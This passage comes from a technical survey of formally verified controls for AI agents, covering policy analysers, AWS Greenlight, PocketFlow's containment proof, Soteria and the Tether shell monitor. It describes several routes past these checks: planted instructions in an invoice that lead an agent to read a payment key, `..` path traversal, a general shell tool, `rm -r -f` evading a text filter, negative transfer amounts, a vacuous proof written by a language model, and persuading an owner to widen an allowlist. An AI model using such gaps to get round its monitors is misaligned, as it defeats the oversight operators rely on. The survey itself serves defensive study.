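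The same tool compares two versions of a rule. Suppose the original allows ports 80 and 443 in production only, and an agent rewrites it as `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`. CEL applies "and" before "or", so the rewritten rule allows port 443 everywhere, and the verifier produces a request from outside production as a counterexample. Policy writers can also express their own requirements as assumptions and assertions. In Google's example, the policy writer assumes that a request has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, and asserts that the policy must refuse it. The verifier finds that a privileged workload can still get into production, because an earlier line of the policy admits it before any check for approval.

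The verifier returns "Inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a custom function it can't interpret. It also explores nested data only to a depth that the user sets. Google claims that the tool produces no false positives, meaning that every violation it reports is real. That claim doesn't rule out missed violations, which are more dangerous than false alarms. A clean result presumably doesn't cover data nested more deeply than the limit.

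NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment with its own rules about files, programs and network connections. NVIDIA says that OpenShell enforces these rules outside the agent's workload and includes formal policy verification. Its prover also uses Z3, but users don't have to write assertions. *Policy Prover*, a third-party guide, explains that the tool encodes the sandbox's current policy and checks whether any concrete values satisfy a dangerous property. Its examples are interactions that are hard to see when reading the settings one at a time, such as a writable mount that overrides a read-only root directory.

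Ready-made checks suit users who would never write an assertion, but they find only the kinds of danger their developers included. There is also little published evidence of how well OpenShell's prover works. The developer zredlined (2026), who submitted a version in Rust, reported that it detected a route for leaking data and a way around write restrictions in a test fixture. This shows that the command works on a prepared example, but not how many flaws the prover would find or miss in policies people actually use.

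### Checking the analyser

An "unsatisfiable" result applies only to the formula the solver checked, so if the rule was mistranslated into that formula, the analysis can find no problem with a dangerous policy. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) addresses this for Cedar with a framework, written in Lean, for building policy analyses and proving them correct.

Each analysis gets two theorems, one for soundness and one for completeness. For example, an analysis that checks whether a set of policies denies every request is sound if the policies deny everything whenever it reports that they do. This rules out missed violations. The analysis is complete if every counterexample it reports is a well-formed request that the policies allow, which rules out false alarms. Both theorems assume that the solver is correct.

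Completeness required a new algorithm. Cedar lets users and resources belong to groups, which can belong to larger groups, and no group may contain itself. Stating that restriction for all possible groups tends to make solvers time out, so SymCert states it only for the finite set of groups that the policies can reach. The solver's answers can therefore be invalid outside that set. In one of Torlak's examples, a policy lets users of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses. The solver correctly finds that a course called "Lean 101" qualifies, but its answer also includes a category that is its own ancestor. SymCert keeps the solver's choices for the groups in the finite set, removes the memberships of everything else, and extracts a finite request that Cedar could receive. Torlak proves that this repair never changes how the policies evaluate.

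An earlier attempt to prove the translator correct in Dafny took about 8,000 lines, covered only part of Cedar, and was hard to maintain. Torlak instead split the theorem into two simpler properties. First, translating a rule must give the same result as running it if every value in the request is known. Second, translating a rule and then filling in any unknown values must give the same result as filling them in and then translating. Together these imply that the formula matches Cedar's behaviour on every request, and the final step takes four lines of Lean.

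The proofs for the framework took 505 hours, compared with 158 for the code, and exposed subtle bugs in how the translator simplified formulas and handled errors. With the framework finished, Torlak wrote five analyses for an AWS service in less than an hour and proved them correct in seven more hours. A demonstration tool then ran 1,527 queries on eight example applications in about 23 seconds. It found probable mistakes in three of the eight, where one rule made another redundant or unintentionally overrode it. The examples came from Cedar's developers and had 57 policies in total, so they are better evidence of the tool's speed than of its usefulness on a large company's rules.

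The production service runs a Rust version instead of the verified Lean code. AWS tests the Rust version against the Lean one every day, as it does for Cedar's engine. The theorems also assume that every user and resource mentioned in the policies or the request exists in the application's data. Torlak explains that almost any interesting property would fail without this assumption. The assumption matters in a running system because looking up a missing record can produce an error, and Cedar ignores a forbid rule that produces an error. A shop could therefore have a valid proof that its policy blocks some refund and still pay it when the customer's record is missing.

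### AWS Greenlight

AWS announced Greenlight in preview at re:Invent 2026, its annual conference. Greenlight writes rules as well as checking them, whereas Google's verifier starts from a rule somebody has already written. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes the process. A company selects material such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, AWS's name for methods of this kind, to flag conflicting rules and find ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. The company can see which scenarios and recorded calls a change would block before accepting it. It can later supply new logs, and Greenlight proposes updates for people to approve.

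After approval, the rules go to a separate enforcement component, either the gateway in AgentCore or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents that AWS describes as powered by Dogwood. AWS has offered policy checks on tool calls in the gateway since December 2025. Amazon said at that launch that customers could write rules in ordinary language, such as one blocking refunds over $1,000. Both components run the check outside the software that drives the agent. UA.News' *Amazon's AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*, citing Fortune, reports that an agent in Strands Box can't see or modify its rules.

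According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that the product's mathematics leaves no chance of misinterpretation and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. He also said that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 loops without a mistake (0.999^1000 is closer to 37%). The arithmetic is a good argument for checking every call, but it has no bearing on whether the rules are right. A wrong rule gives the same wrong answer on all 1,000 loops, and Garman's claim covers only the rules as specified.

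Shawn Bice, an AWS vice president, was more careful in an interview with the Czech magazine Computertrends. He said that a proof applies only to the policies and the system the customer has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several. He declined to estimate how long it takes to turn a company's policies into rules, because the requirements of legal, financial and other teams may contradict one another. Greenlight can point out a contradiction, but people have to decide which requirement takes priority.

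Bice also gave an example that shows how much depends on the way a rule is modelled. He said an airline could give its agent the rule that it must never abandon a passenger. An enforcement component can only allow or block tool calls, and blocking every call would leave passengers stranded. To enforce anything like Bice's rule, somebody has to replace it with conditions on particular calls, such as refusing to cancel a booking until the agent has confirmed another seat. Those conditions can be checked, but they don't help a passenger whose flight was cancelled because of weather and whom the agent has forgotten. InfoQ reports that rules about what must eventually happen are on the roadmap for Dogwood, the language that Marc Brooker, Joseph Tassarotti and Jean-Baptiste Tristan of AWS released in August 2026.

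Dogwood raises a more awkward problem for Greenlight, because Cedar's analysis tools don't support the conditions on past events that Dogwood adds. Many of the rules companies want need these conditions, such as a rule requiring an approval before a payment. InfoQ says AWS made Dogwood a separate language because of this loss of analysis. The verified analyses therefore can't check the rules with the most complicated behaviour. AWS may have built other methods for Greenlight, and Bice did speak of examining combinations of tool calls, but the press accounts don't explain how Greenlight does this or which temporal rules it covers.

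AWS's record counts in the product's favour. The company has analysed cloud permissions this way for over a decade, and one of its analysers, Zelkova, runs about a billion times a day. But Torlak notes that Zelkova's translation into formulas is not complete and that, unlike SymCert, nobody has formally verified it. Zelkova also analyses rules already written in a precise language, whereas Greenlight's first step starts from English.

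### From written policy to formal rule

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes one such translator, which splits a document into separate rules, sets aside those Dogwood can't express, and has a language model translate the rest. A compiler then checks that each result parses and uses only names that exist in the agent's list of tools. If a rule fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, for a limited number of rounds.

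Some of the rules set aside are clear, but Dogwood can't express them. For example, it can't block transfers at weekends because it has no days of the week or holiday calendar. Others are too broad, like a requirement to act in the customer's best interest. AWS filters out both kinds before translation because a model might otherwise turn them into rules that compile but enforce the wrong thing.

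A rule can also compile and still be wrong in ways that are hard to see. AWS's example document for a bank caps an agent's transfers at $50,000 in any 12 hours but doesn't specify whether blocked and failed transfers count. The translator counted every attempt, which AWS calls the safer reading for a cap. A rule that added up only completed transfers would miss any still in progress, much as the shop's counter missed a simultaneous refund.

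Counting attempts also causes problems. If the agent asks for $60,000 by mistake, the rule blocks the transfer but still adds the $60,000 to the total, so it blocks every further transfer in that session for 12 hours. The tool also declares the amount as an ordinary integer, and the printed rule sets no lower limit, so an agent could request a transfer of −$50,000. Any sensible bank would reject the request, but the attempt would still count, and the agent could then transfer $100,000 with a recorded total of exactly $50,000. A second rule requiring positive amounts would close this gap. An SMT query found the same kind of hole in the shop's single-refund rule, but finding this one would require analysing sequences of calls, as the proofs behind the Tether monitor do for shell commands.

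*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured one kind of translation error. Its compiler uses a 26-billion-parameter open-weight language model to extract rules from a written policy, and then checks those rules against the list of tools. The checks use no prover or solver. They look for structural faults, meaning rules that can't work whatever the policy's author intended. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The extracted rule blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could start. Another rule required the user's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status.

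The team tested the compiler on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service under a written policy. The checks repaired or rejected 36.7% of the 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13.2% of the 53 for a shop. A larger, more capable model made fewer such errors, but six of its 91 candidates still referred to an argument that the tool doesn't accept. These figures are a lower bound on translation errors, because a rule with the wrong dollar limit would pass every check.

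Even so, the surviving rules greatly reduced violations. Without them, 66.3% of the airline agent's state-changing calls broke the policy (234 of 353), compared with 2.6% with them (3 of 116). For the shop, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. These rates measure violations of the researchers' own formal encoding of the policy, and the result depends on how one reads a clause about confirmation. On a more lenient reading, the airline agent's rate without the rules was 36.8%. The compiler's developers ran this evaluation themselves, but they counted actual calls and reported failures, which is much more than AWS has offered for Greenlight's drafting.

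In a test on AgentDojo's simulated bank, the rules blocked every payment to an attacker's account. In 8 of 288 trials, however, planted instructions led the agent to send money to someone the customer had paid before. This was a flaw in the written policy, which allows such payments. In a travel test, the agent made a forbidden calendar entry because the compiled rule was less strict than the clause it came from, a translation error that the structural checks had missed. With the rules in place, the agent's success rate on the bank's ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, partly because they blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself.

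*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a much stricter mechanism for financial firms. Harmonic's AI theorem prover, Aristotle, translates a firm's policies into Lean. Whenever a trading agent proposes an action, the system tries to prove that the action satisfies the policies, and blocks it unless Lean accepts a proof. Rashie claims that this gives certainty comparable to that of cryptography, at microsecond speeds.

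The evidence doesn't support either half of that claim. The section on "Translation Error Rates" reports no error rate, but explains that Lean rejects faulty proofs and Aristotle then repairs them. This wouldn't catch a mistranslated policy, because Lean checks the proof, not whether the statement it proves matches the original policy. Rashie's sample policy forbids trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. If Aristotle wrote that as 10% of total capital, Lean would compile it and approve trades that exceed the real limit, with valid proofs. The speed figure of 5 microseconds comes from AWS's tests of Cedar, where a compiled Lean program evaluated access requests, which is a different task from checking a proof about a trade.

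Another weak point is that the design stores the firm's limits as axioms, and contradictory axioms are as dangerous in Lean as in Dafny. If one document sets a limit at $50,000 and another sets the same limit at $100,000, Lean will accept both, and will then accept a proof that any trade complies. Rashie expects Aristotle to repair inconsistencies, but the compiler might not flag this one. Cedar handles a conflict between a permit and a forbid rule more safely, by denying the request. Rashie does identify the translation step as the system's main vulnerability and discusses attackers who might manipulate it.

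### What a human reviewer can add

A person still has to decide whether each rule means what the written policy meant. AWS returns every generated rule next to the sentence it came from and says that validation can't confirm the author's meaning. Comparing the two should catch a wrong number or a missing condition. It is less likely to catch the negative transfer, where the rule appears to match the sentence and the problem is something neither mentions.

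Replaying old calls through a new rule helps find rules that block too much. Yu and colleagues did this during development and found that one rule refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had completed its task properly. Rules that block too little are harder to find this way, since the logs of a well-behaved agent contain few calls that should be blocked. Solvers can generate the missing cases, such as a refund with no amount, and a compliance officer who can't read Cedar can still say whether such a call should go through.

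There seems to be little evidence on how many bad rules reviewers catch, and hand-written rules aren't a perfect standard either. Yu and colleagues compared their compiled airline rules with 16 written by hand and found the compiled set not significantly worse, although the sample was too small to show that the two were equally good. Checking would be least reassuring if a language model misread a sentence and then wrote both the rule and the requirement used to check it, because the two would match and the solver would find nothing wrong.

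Policy analysis mainly helps with the first of the six conditions, that the rule matches the intention. It can prove that a rule satisfies a second formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement captures the intention. It assumes that the second and third conditions hold, and a proof about a rule is worth little if the running engine interprets the rule differently. For Cedar, at least, SymCert's proofs and the engine's theorems use the same Lean definition of the language. Policy analysis also assumes the fourth condition, that the facts are true, and temporal rules require it to assume more. InfoQ lists trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage among the things a Dogwood deployment needs. AWS and NVIDIA sensibly address the fifth and sixth conditions by placing the check outside the agent, but analyzing the rules doesn't prove that every action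 goes through that check.

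## An agent framework proved safe for any output of the AI: PocketFlow

A policy engine makes a decision only when other software consults it. In an agent, that software is usually the framework, the program that calls the language model in a loop and runs the tools the model requests. Moon and Varshney put both the check and the proof about it inside the framework. They call this approach containment verification. Their test case is PocketFlow, an open-source framework with a core of about 100 lines of Python.

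A PocketFlow program is a graph of nodes. Each node does one job, such as calling a language model or searching the web, and the framework's main loop then picks the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar loop inside much more code, so PocketFlow is a convenient place to start.

### A procedure that may return anything

Dafny normally checks a procedure by examining its body. In the verified version of PocketFlow, the procedure that represents the AI has no body, so Dafny can rely only on the returned value having the type Action. It accepts the surrounding loop only if the loop obeys the policy for every such value. Moon and Varshney call this procedure a havoc oracle. Its actions can come in any order, name files that don't exist, or follow instructions that an attacker planted. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the AI's training, prompt or intentions.

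There are four kinds of Action. The policy lets the agent read only files inside a workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take at most a fixed number of steps. A simplified version with two kinds of action looks like this:

```
fixed:      root, allowed, max
changing:   reads = [], calls = [], steps = 0

Read(p):    if steps < max and p starts with root:
                add p to reads, add 1 to steps, event = read p
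Call(t):    if steps < max and t is in allowed:
                add t to calls, add 1 to steps, event = call t
otherwise:  change nothing, event = stutter
```

An event stands for an effect on the world outside the framework, and a stutter is a step with no effect, such as a rejected action. This is a transition system, meaning a set of states with rules for moving between them. Moon and Varshney use two. *M* is the short specification. *I* is closer to the running loop and also tracks details such as its history and whether it has halted. Each has its own version of the policy, and three conditions connect them:

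```
Start:   every starting state of I matches a starting state of M.

Step:    if state s of I matches state m of M, and I moves from s to s'
         on action a with event e, then M can move from m to some m'
         on the same action a with some event f,
         where s' matches m' and e matches f.

Safety:  if these states and events match and M's policy permits f,
         then I's policy permits e.
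```

The soundness theorem assumes that these conditions hold and that *M*'s policy permits every event *M* can produce, whatever the action. It follows that *I*'s policy permits every event *I* can produce, whatever sequence of actions the AI returns.

The proof starts with any run of *I*, whose starting state matches a starting state of *M*. If *M* receives the same actions that the AI returned in that run, the step condition guarantees a matching move of *M* for each move of *I*. By induction, the whole run of *I* has a matching run of *M*. *M*'s policy permits every event in *M*'s run, so by the safety condition, the events in *I*'s run are also permitted. The proof never needs to predict which action the AI will return next.

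Dafny also needs an invariant, a fact that holds in every state the loop can reach. Part of the invariant is that the step count never exceeds the maximum. Without an invariant, Dafny would have to prove the step condition even for impossible states, such as one where the count is already over the maximum.

All three conditions limit what *I* may do, but none requires it to do anything useful. A loop that rejected every action would satisfy the theorem, like the refund check that always returned deny.

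### A forbidden read, step by step

Suppose the shop's agent summarises invoices in `/shop/invoices`, and one invoice contains hidden instructions to read the owner's payment key. The language model falls for it and writes:

```
action: read_file
parameters:
  path: /home/owner/payment-key.txt
```

This is YAML, a text format for structured data. In the examples in PocketFlow's *Agent*, a prompt asks the language model for a block like this, and ordinary Python code cuts the block out of the response and loads it. With the verified loop, the request would then go through these steps:

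| Step | What happens | Proved or trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The language model asks for the key file | Neither, because the proof allows any action |
| Parsing | Python code turns the text into an Action | Trusted |
| Handover | A small adapter passes the Action to the loop | Trusted |
| Check | The loop finds that the path is outside the workspace | Proved in Dafny; compiler trusted |
| Rejection | The loop adds nothing to its list of reads, and the formal model records a stutter | Proved in Dafny; compiler trusted |
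| Effect | The file stays closed | Trusted, because other code might be able to open it |

The parser's job is easier here than in many systems because the loop checks whatever path the parser produces. Even a garbled path does no harm, as long as the code that opens the file uses the same value the loop checked. The parser must still produce a genuine Action, and Python doesn't enforce this. The example parser in PocketFlow's documentation checks that a search request contains a search term, but not that the term is text, and YAML reads an unquoted `2024` as a number. A number in place of a path would probably just crash the loop, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

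The rule about paths has a more serious weakness, because the theorem establishes only that every recorded path starts with the workspace root. The path `/shop/invoices/../../home/owner/payment-key.txt` starts with `/shop/invoices`, but each `..` moves up one folder, so it leads to the key file. A folder called `/shop/invoices-private` would also pass a plain comparison of text. The usual fix is to resolve the path to its real location before checking it. The theorem doesn't require this, so the code that resolves paths must also be trusted.

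A developer who installs PocketFlow gets the original, unverified loop. PocketFlow's *Chapter 3*, a machine-generated tutorial on the project's site, reproduces parts of that loop's code, where an "action" is only a label that selects the next node. If no edge has that label, the loop follows the default edge if one exists. If a shop's agent has a default edge to its refund node, a misspelt label could trigger a refund. Effects also bypass the original loop, since a search node calls the search function itself. To get the guarantee, a developer has to run the Python that Dafny generates and send every effect through it.

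Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their theorem is about *I*, not the running Python. They tested the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones.

### Specifications written by language models

Writing a specification and its proofs for an unfamiliar framework takes a lot of expert time, so Moon and Varshney automated the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs. Their pipeline maps the workflow's graph, describes the interface of each node, and generates a specification for each path. If Dafny rejects a proof, the language model can try again, but it may edit only the proof file.

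A language model that can see the code may write a specification that merely describes what the code does. For example, if a bug lets the loop read files in `/tmp`, a specification copied from the code would permit reads in the workspace or in `/tmp`, and the buggy loop would satisfy it. To prevent this, the pipeline hides the implementation while the language model derives the safety property, giving the model only the interface description and a template for the property.

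Moon and Varshney use information theory to describe the effect of this barrier. Given the interface description, the template and the language model's weights, the property contains no further information about the implementation. This is true, but the interface description and the weights can themselves contain such information. Another step of the pipeline wrote the interface description using the code, and could have copied a mistake into it. PocketFlow's source has been public since 2024, so the weights may well contain some of it.

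Each specification then had to pass three gates before the final proof attempt:

- Dafny must be able to parse and type-check it within 30 seconds.
- If the pipeline empties the proofs and strips the invariant down to basic well-formedness, verification must fail. A specification that still passes demands too little.
- If a language model plants a plausible mistake in the proof file, verification must fail.

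The team ran the pipeline on two workflows, a file-reading agent and an agent that looks up documents to answer questions, each with and without the barrier. In all four runs, every path passed the gates and Dafny completed every required proof. Checking a path took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, and a run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Runs without the barrier used 25–56% more tokens because the language model also had to read the code.

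### A safety condition about nothing

One of those successful proofs was nearly worthless. The document agent may read only documents on an approved list, and it stores the identifier of each one in a field called `docs_read`. The template for the safety property had no such field. The closest match was `tool_calls`, with its condition that every recorded tool call is on the allowlist:

```
for every j with 0 ≤ j < length(tool_calls):
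    tool_calls[j] is in allowed_tools
```

With the barrier in place, the language model had no access to the names in the code, so it used the template's fields. It recorded each read of a document as a tool call and checked it against `allowed_tools`. The names were odd, but the condition still restricted which documents the agent could read.

Without the barrier, the language model identified `docs_read` as a different field and left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step, so the list was always empty. Because no *j* satisfies 0 ≤ *j* < 0, the condition was true in every state, and would have been true even if the agent had read every document in the store. Dafny accepted the proof and all three gates passed.

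The gates did not catch this because they test the proof as a whole. Removing the invariant breaks other parts of the proof, such as the part about the loop's history, so verification fails as the gate requires. That failure shows that some part of the specification has content, but not that each safety condition does.

A person reading the output might have caught the mistake, because the language model had left a comment saying that this workflow had no tool allowlist to check. Moon and Varshney propose an automatic check that `tool_calls` is non-empty in at least one reachable state. This would catch a list that is always empty, but not one that omits only some calls. If the document agent could also send email through an allowlisted tool, `tool_calls` would contain the email calls and the check would pass, but the document reads would still go unchecked.

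The barrier helped here, but we can't infer how often it would help elsewhere from two small workflows with one run for each setting. Anyone who deploys such a system still needs to compare the effects listed in the specification with those listed in the program.

### What a more capable AI can still do

The abstract of a talk by Moon claims that the proof applies whether the AI is narrow or superintelligent, aligned or adversarial, with a guarantee that covers "the modeled action boundary" (Moon and Varshney). This is true of the theorem itself, because a superintelligent system has the same set of Action values to choose from as a small chatbot, and the Dafny proof covers all of them.

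The deployed system also depends on the trusted parts, and Moon and Varshney argue that these don't get weaker as AI improves. Whether the parser has a flaw, for example, doesn't depend on which language model is running. But a more capable AI is more likely to find the flaw and use it. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 5% chance that an exploitable gap exists. If a weak agent would find it 1% of the time, the risk from gaps is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%. If a much stronger agent would find it 90% of the time, the risk is 4.5%, which is 90 times as high. The risk can therefore grow a great deal as AI improves, but it can't exceed the 5% chance that a gap exists.

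That ceiling is still valuable. If another language model judges each action instead, a more capable agent may become better at persuading the judge, and nothing stops the failure rate from approaching 100%.

An AI can also do harm without breaking the policy. An agent might read a customer list in its workspace and send it to a stranger with an allowlisted email tool. The policy permits both actions because it doesn't restrict where data goes. The agent could also write a convincing report that leads the shop's owner to add a dangerous tool to the allowlist. An earlier abstract by Moon and Varshney referred to "every possible AI output", which they later narrowed to every typed action value. The narrower wording is better because the theorem doesn't cover outputs like a persuasive report. They explicitly leave deception and manipulation to other methods.

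The largest assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified loop. Direct Python calls or open access to files or the network would break this assumption, so they recommend also running the agent in a sandbox.

A general shell tool makes the guarantee almost empty even if every action goes through the loop. Suppose the shop adds `run_shell` to the allowlist, and the agent calls it with this command:

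```
cat /home/owner/payment-key.txt
```

The loop permits the call because the tool is on the allowlist, and the shell then prints the payment key. The theorem still holds even though the agent now has the key. The agent never used the Read action, so the list of reads contains nothing outside the workspace, every recorded tool call is on the allowlist, and the step count is within its limit.

The guarantee is therefore strongest for agents with a few specific tools, but developers often want general ones. PocketFlow's documentation recommends "programmable" actions, such as letting the agent write database queries, over fixed ones. An allowlist that contains only the name of the query tool can't distinguish a query for one order from a query for every customer's address. As language models improve, they will probably use such tools better, which will give developers more reason to provide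 them. Developers may then choose interfaces for which the theorem proves less.

A language model also writes some of the trusted parts. The pipeline generates the functions that match states and events of *I* to those of *M*, and Moon and Varshney count these functions in the trusted computing base. A developer who wants the result to hold regardless of any AI's intentions has to review them, or at least make sure that the system being contained didn't write them.

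### Soteria: proving the plan instead of the framework

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies Dafny at a different point. It asks the agent for a plan before acting and tries to prove that the plan follows the rules. Checking the plan in advance may keep a blocked action from leaving the agent stuck halfway through a task.

In one example, an airline agent must confirm that a customer hasn't flown any part of a booking before cancelling it. The language model writes its plan in a small language, as a graph whose edges are tool calls with conditions on when to follow them. Dafny checks three things: that every tool call receives valid arguments, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. For the third check, the encoding keeps a log of calls that exists only in the proof, and Dafny must show at each end point that:

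```
for every call c in the log that cancels a booking,
there is an earlier call d that checked the same booking,
and the result of d was "not flown"
```

Suppose a plan looks up the booking, confirms that the customer made it within 24 hours, and then cancels it. The plan fails this check because no path includes the call *d*. Soteria rejects the plan before running any tool and tells the language model which rule the plan broke. It can also check that a required step comes after an action, such as reading a file back after writing it.

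These proofs assume that each tool behaves as described and that the plan has no loops. In the usual mode, the agent may also depart from its plan, so a separate monitor checks every proposed call against the same rules. If no plan passes Dafny after several attempts, Soteria continues with a partly verified one. A stricter mode accepts only fully verified plans and blocks any call outside the plan.

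He and colleagues tested the usual mode on 207 tasks with four language models and found no violations of their rules. The best competing method avoided violations in 93% of tasks. But Soteria's monitor blocks calls using essentially the same formulas that the evaluation uses to count violations, so a working monitor should score 100%. The researchers also corrected some of those formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The score doesn't show how well the formulas match the airline's written policy.

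The team also added the components one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, the agent committed 13 violations with an unverified plan and 10 with Dafny checking the plan. It committed 12 once the planner could also reuse standard procedures, and none once the monitor was added. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the counts at the same four stages were 27, 24, 22 and zero. The proofs prevented few violations because the agent didn't have to follow the proved plan.

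The plans were meant to help the agent finish its work, and there is some evidence that they did. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. It's unclear how much of this gain comes from the proofs, because no experiment tested the monitor with an unverified plan. The advantage may also depend on the number of planning retries. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and three retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor without plans, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

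Soteria also has trouble with a general shell. One of its rules for terminal work forbids `rm -rf`, a command that deletes folders and everything in them. If the monitor only searches for that text, it will miss `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing. To enforce a rule against deletion, a monitor has to determine what a command does.

### From the proofs to the six conditions

Moon and Varshney prove half of the second condition. Their loop never permits an event that the policy forbids, but it may refuse events that the policy permits. For the third condition, refinement connects the specification to the detailed transition system. The step from that system to Python depends on Dafny's compiler and on tests, much as AuthV2 depended on its own compiler. Soteria's proofs concern the plan. In the usual mode, Soteria's safety depends on the monitor, and He and colleagues report no proof about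 it. A developer could, in principle, build that monitor into a verified loop.

Neither project proves the first condition, that the rules express what people meant. The path containing `..` and the empty list of tool calls both show that a proof can be valid even when the rules don't match the intention. The fifth condition, that every action passes through the check, remains an assumption for the verified loop, but the design makes this assumption easier to inspect. A reviewer can look for other ways an action could leave the framework instead of checking that every node calls a policy engine. Neither project proves the sixth condition, that the hardware, operating system and configuration leave the check intact.

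PocketFlow depends less than Soteria on the fourth condition, that the facts are true. Its policy uses only the proposed action, a step counter and three fixed settings (the workspace folder, the tool allowlist and the step limit), so few facts can be wrong. Soteria's rules use the results of earlier tool calls, which can go out of date. For example, if the agent confirms that a customer hasn't flown, and the plane takes off before the agent cancels the booking, the log still contains the required check and the monitor allows the cancellation.

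## A monitor for shell commands that tracks where data has gone: Tether

PocketFlow's verified loop can permit or forbid a shell tool, but its theorem doesn't distinguish harmless shell commands from dangerous ones. A monitor often can't predict a command's effects from its text alone. `python report.py` does whatever the file `report.py` contains, and the agent may have just written that file. Other commands contain variables whose values depend on earlier commands. Even a simple command can become dangerous. For example, uploading a report is harmless until somebody copies a customer list into it.

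Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities developed Tether, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system instead of trying to predict what the command will do. Tether then infers what the command did from its requests to the operating system. If the policy allows all the inferred actions, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

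### From a command to a list of actions

To open a file or use the network, a program normally has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system. Tether's Isolate component records these calls with strace, a standard Linux tool. Isolate also puts a temporary layer over the real disk, so a command can read the real files but its changes go only into the layer.

Tether handles network traffic differently because it cannot undo a sent message. A proxy holds each outgoing request while Tether checks everything the command has done so far. The proxy then forwards or drops the request. If a command makes a permitted request and then does something forbidden, Tether can still discard the command's file changes, but the request has already been sent.

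One command can make thousands of system calls. Isolate reduces them to a short list of abstract actions, of which there are eleven kinds. For files, the kind of action depends on what a process has read before it writes:

- If it has read no files, Isolate records a write.
- If it has read one file, Isolate records a copy from that file.
- If it has read several, Isolate records that the process combined them.
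- If it prints to the terminal, Isolate records that the agent has read all those files, because the output goes into the agent's context, the text that the language model works from.

Isolate doesn't follow individual bytes inside a program. If a script reads the company's inventory and then writes the word "done" to a status file, Isolate records that data was copied from the inventory to the status file. It deliberately infers too many data flows to avoid missing real ones, so Tether sometimes blocks harmless work.

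### The same upload, allowed and then denied

Tether gives each file a label that indicates how restricted its contents are, and it keeps another label for the agent's context. In the running example from Sistla and colleagues, the inventory `servers.csv` is Sensitive and everything else starts as Public. A rule allows the agent to upload a file to GitHub, a site for sharing code, only if the file's label is Public. The agent uploads a harmless report, copies the inventory over it, and runs the upload command again:

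| Step | Inferred action | Decision | `servers.csv` | `report.txt` | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | Sensitive | Public | Public |
| 1 | upload `report.txt` | Allow | Sensitive | Public | Public |
| 2 | copy `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | Allow | Sensitive | Sensitive | Public |
| 3 | upload `report.txt` | Deny | Sensitive | Sensitive | Public |

The two upload commands are identical, so a monitor that checks only the current request, as Cedar does, must treat both the same way. OpenShell's lists of permitted paths and hosts would allow all three steps. If the agent first copied the inventory through several temporary files, Tether would still deny the upload because each copy inherits the label. Dogwood logs events but doesn't label files, so it would need a separate rule for each number of copies.

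The labels change according to fixed rules. In simplified form, four of them are:

```
read(r):        context  := context ⊔ label(r)
write(r):       label(r) := label(r) ⊔ context
copy(r, d):     label(d) := label(r)
upload(r, h):   no change
```

The symbol ⊔ gives the least strict label that is at least as strict as both inputs, so Public ⊔ Sensitive is Sensitive. Copying replaces the destination's label because the old contents are gone. If the agent copied a public template over the report, it could upload the report again.

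Tether's actual labels have two parts. One part ranks confidentiality as Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, and the other marks data as Trusted or Untrusted. The ⊔ operation treats the two parts separately:

```
(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted)
```

If an agent has read both the inventory and a stranger's web page, its context is therefore Sensitive and Untrusted. A policy can use the Untrusted label to keep text from strangers out of important files.

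None of the eleven actions lowers the context's label, so in a long session the monitor can end up blocking harmless commands. Suppose the agent runs a script that counts the rows in the inventory and prints the number. Isolate records that the agent has read the file, so the context becomes Sensitive. The fuller version of the upload rule also checks the context, so it now denies every upload to GitHub, including the harmless status reports that the user wanted to allow. Sistla and colleagues note that an action for lowering labels would be easy to add to the language. Somebody would then have to decide when lowering a label is safe.

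### What Lean checks

The state *S* of the monitor consists of the context's label *T*, the agent's privilege level and the labels of all files and network hosts. Let *δ(S, a)* be the state after action *a*, and let *Π(S, a)* be the policy's decision. The monitored transition function is:

```
next(S, a)  =  δ(S, a)    if Π(S, a) = allow
               S          if Π(S, a) = deny
```

Sistla and colleagues proved four properties in Lean that hold for every policy in Tether's language:

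- Adding a more permissive rule never overturns a denial by an existing rule.
- If one policy requires another, nothing in the first can override a denial by the second.
- The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.
- A denied action leaves the state unchanged.

The last property follows immediately from the definition of the transition function. The other three help people who combine policies from several teams. None of the four protects any particular secret, since a policy that allowed everything would satisfy them all.

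Protecting secrets requires theorems about a particular policy. The policy in the experiments has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for it, which hold for any starting labels and any finite sequence of allowed actions. Two of them are:

Under the "no secret access" property, a context that starts at Sensitive or below stays at Sensitive or below, and no data that starts as Secret ever reaches it.

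No exfiltration:   data that starts as Secret reaches only local hosts;
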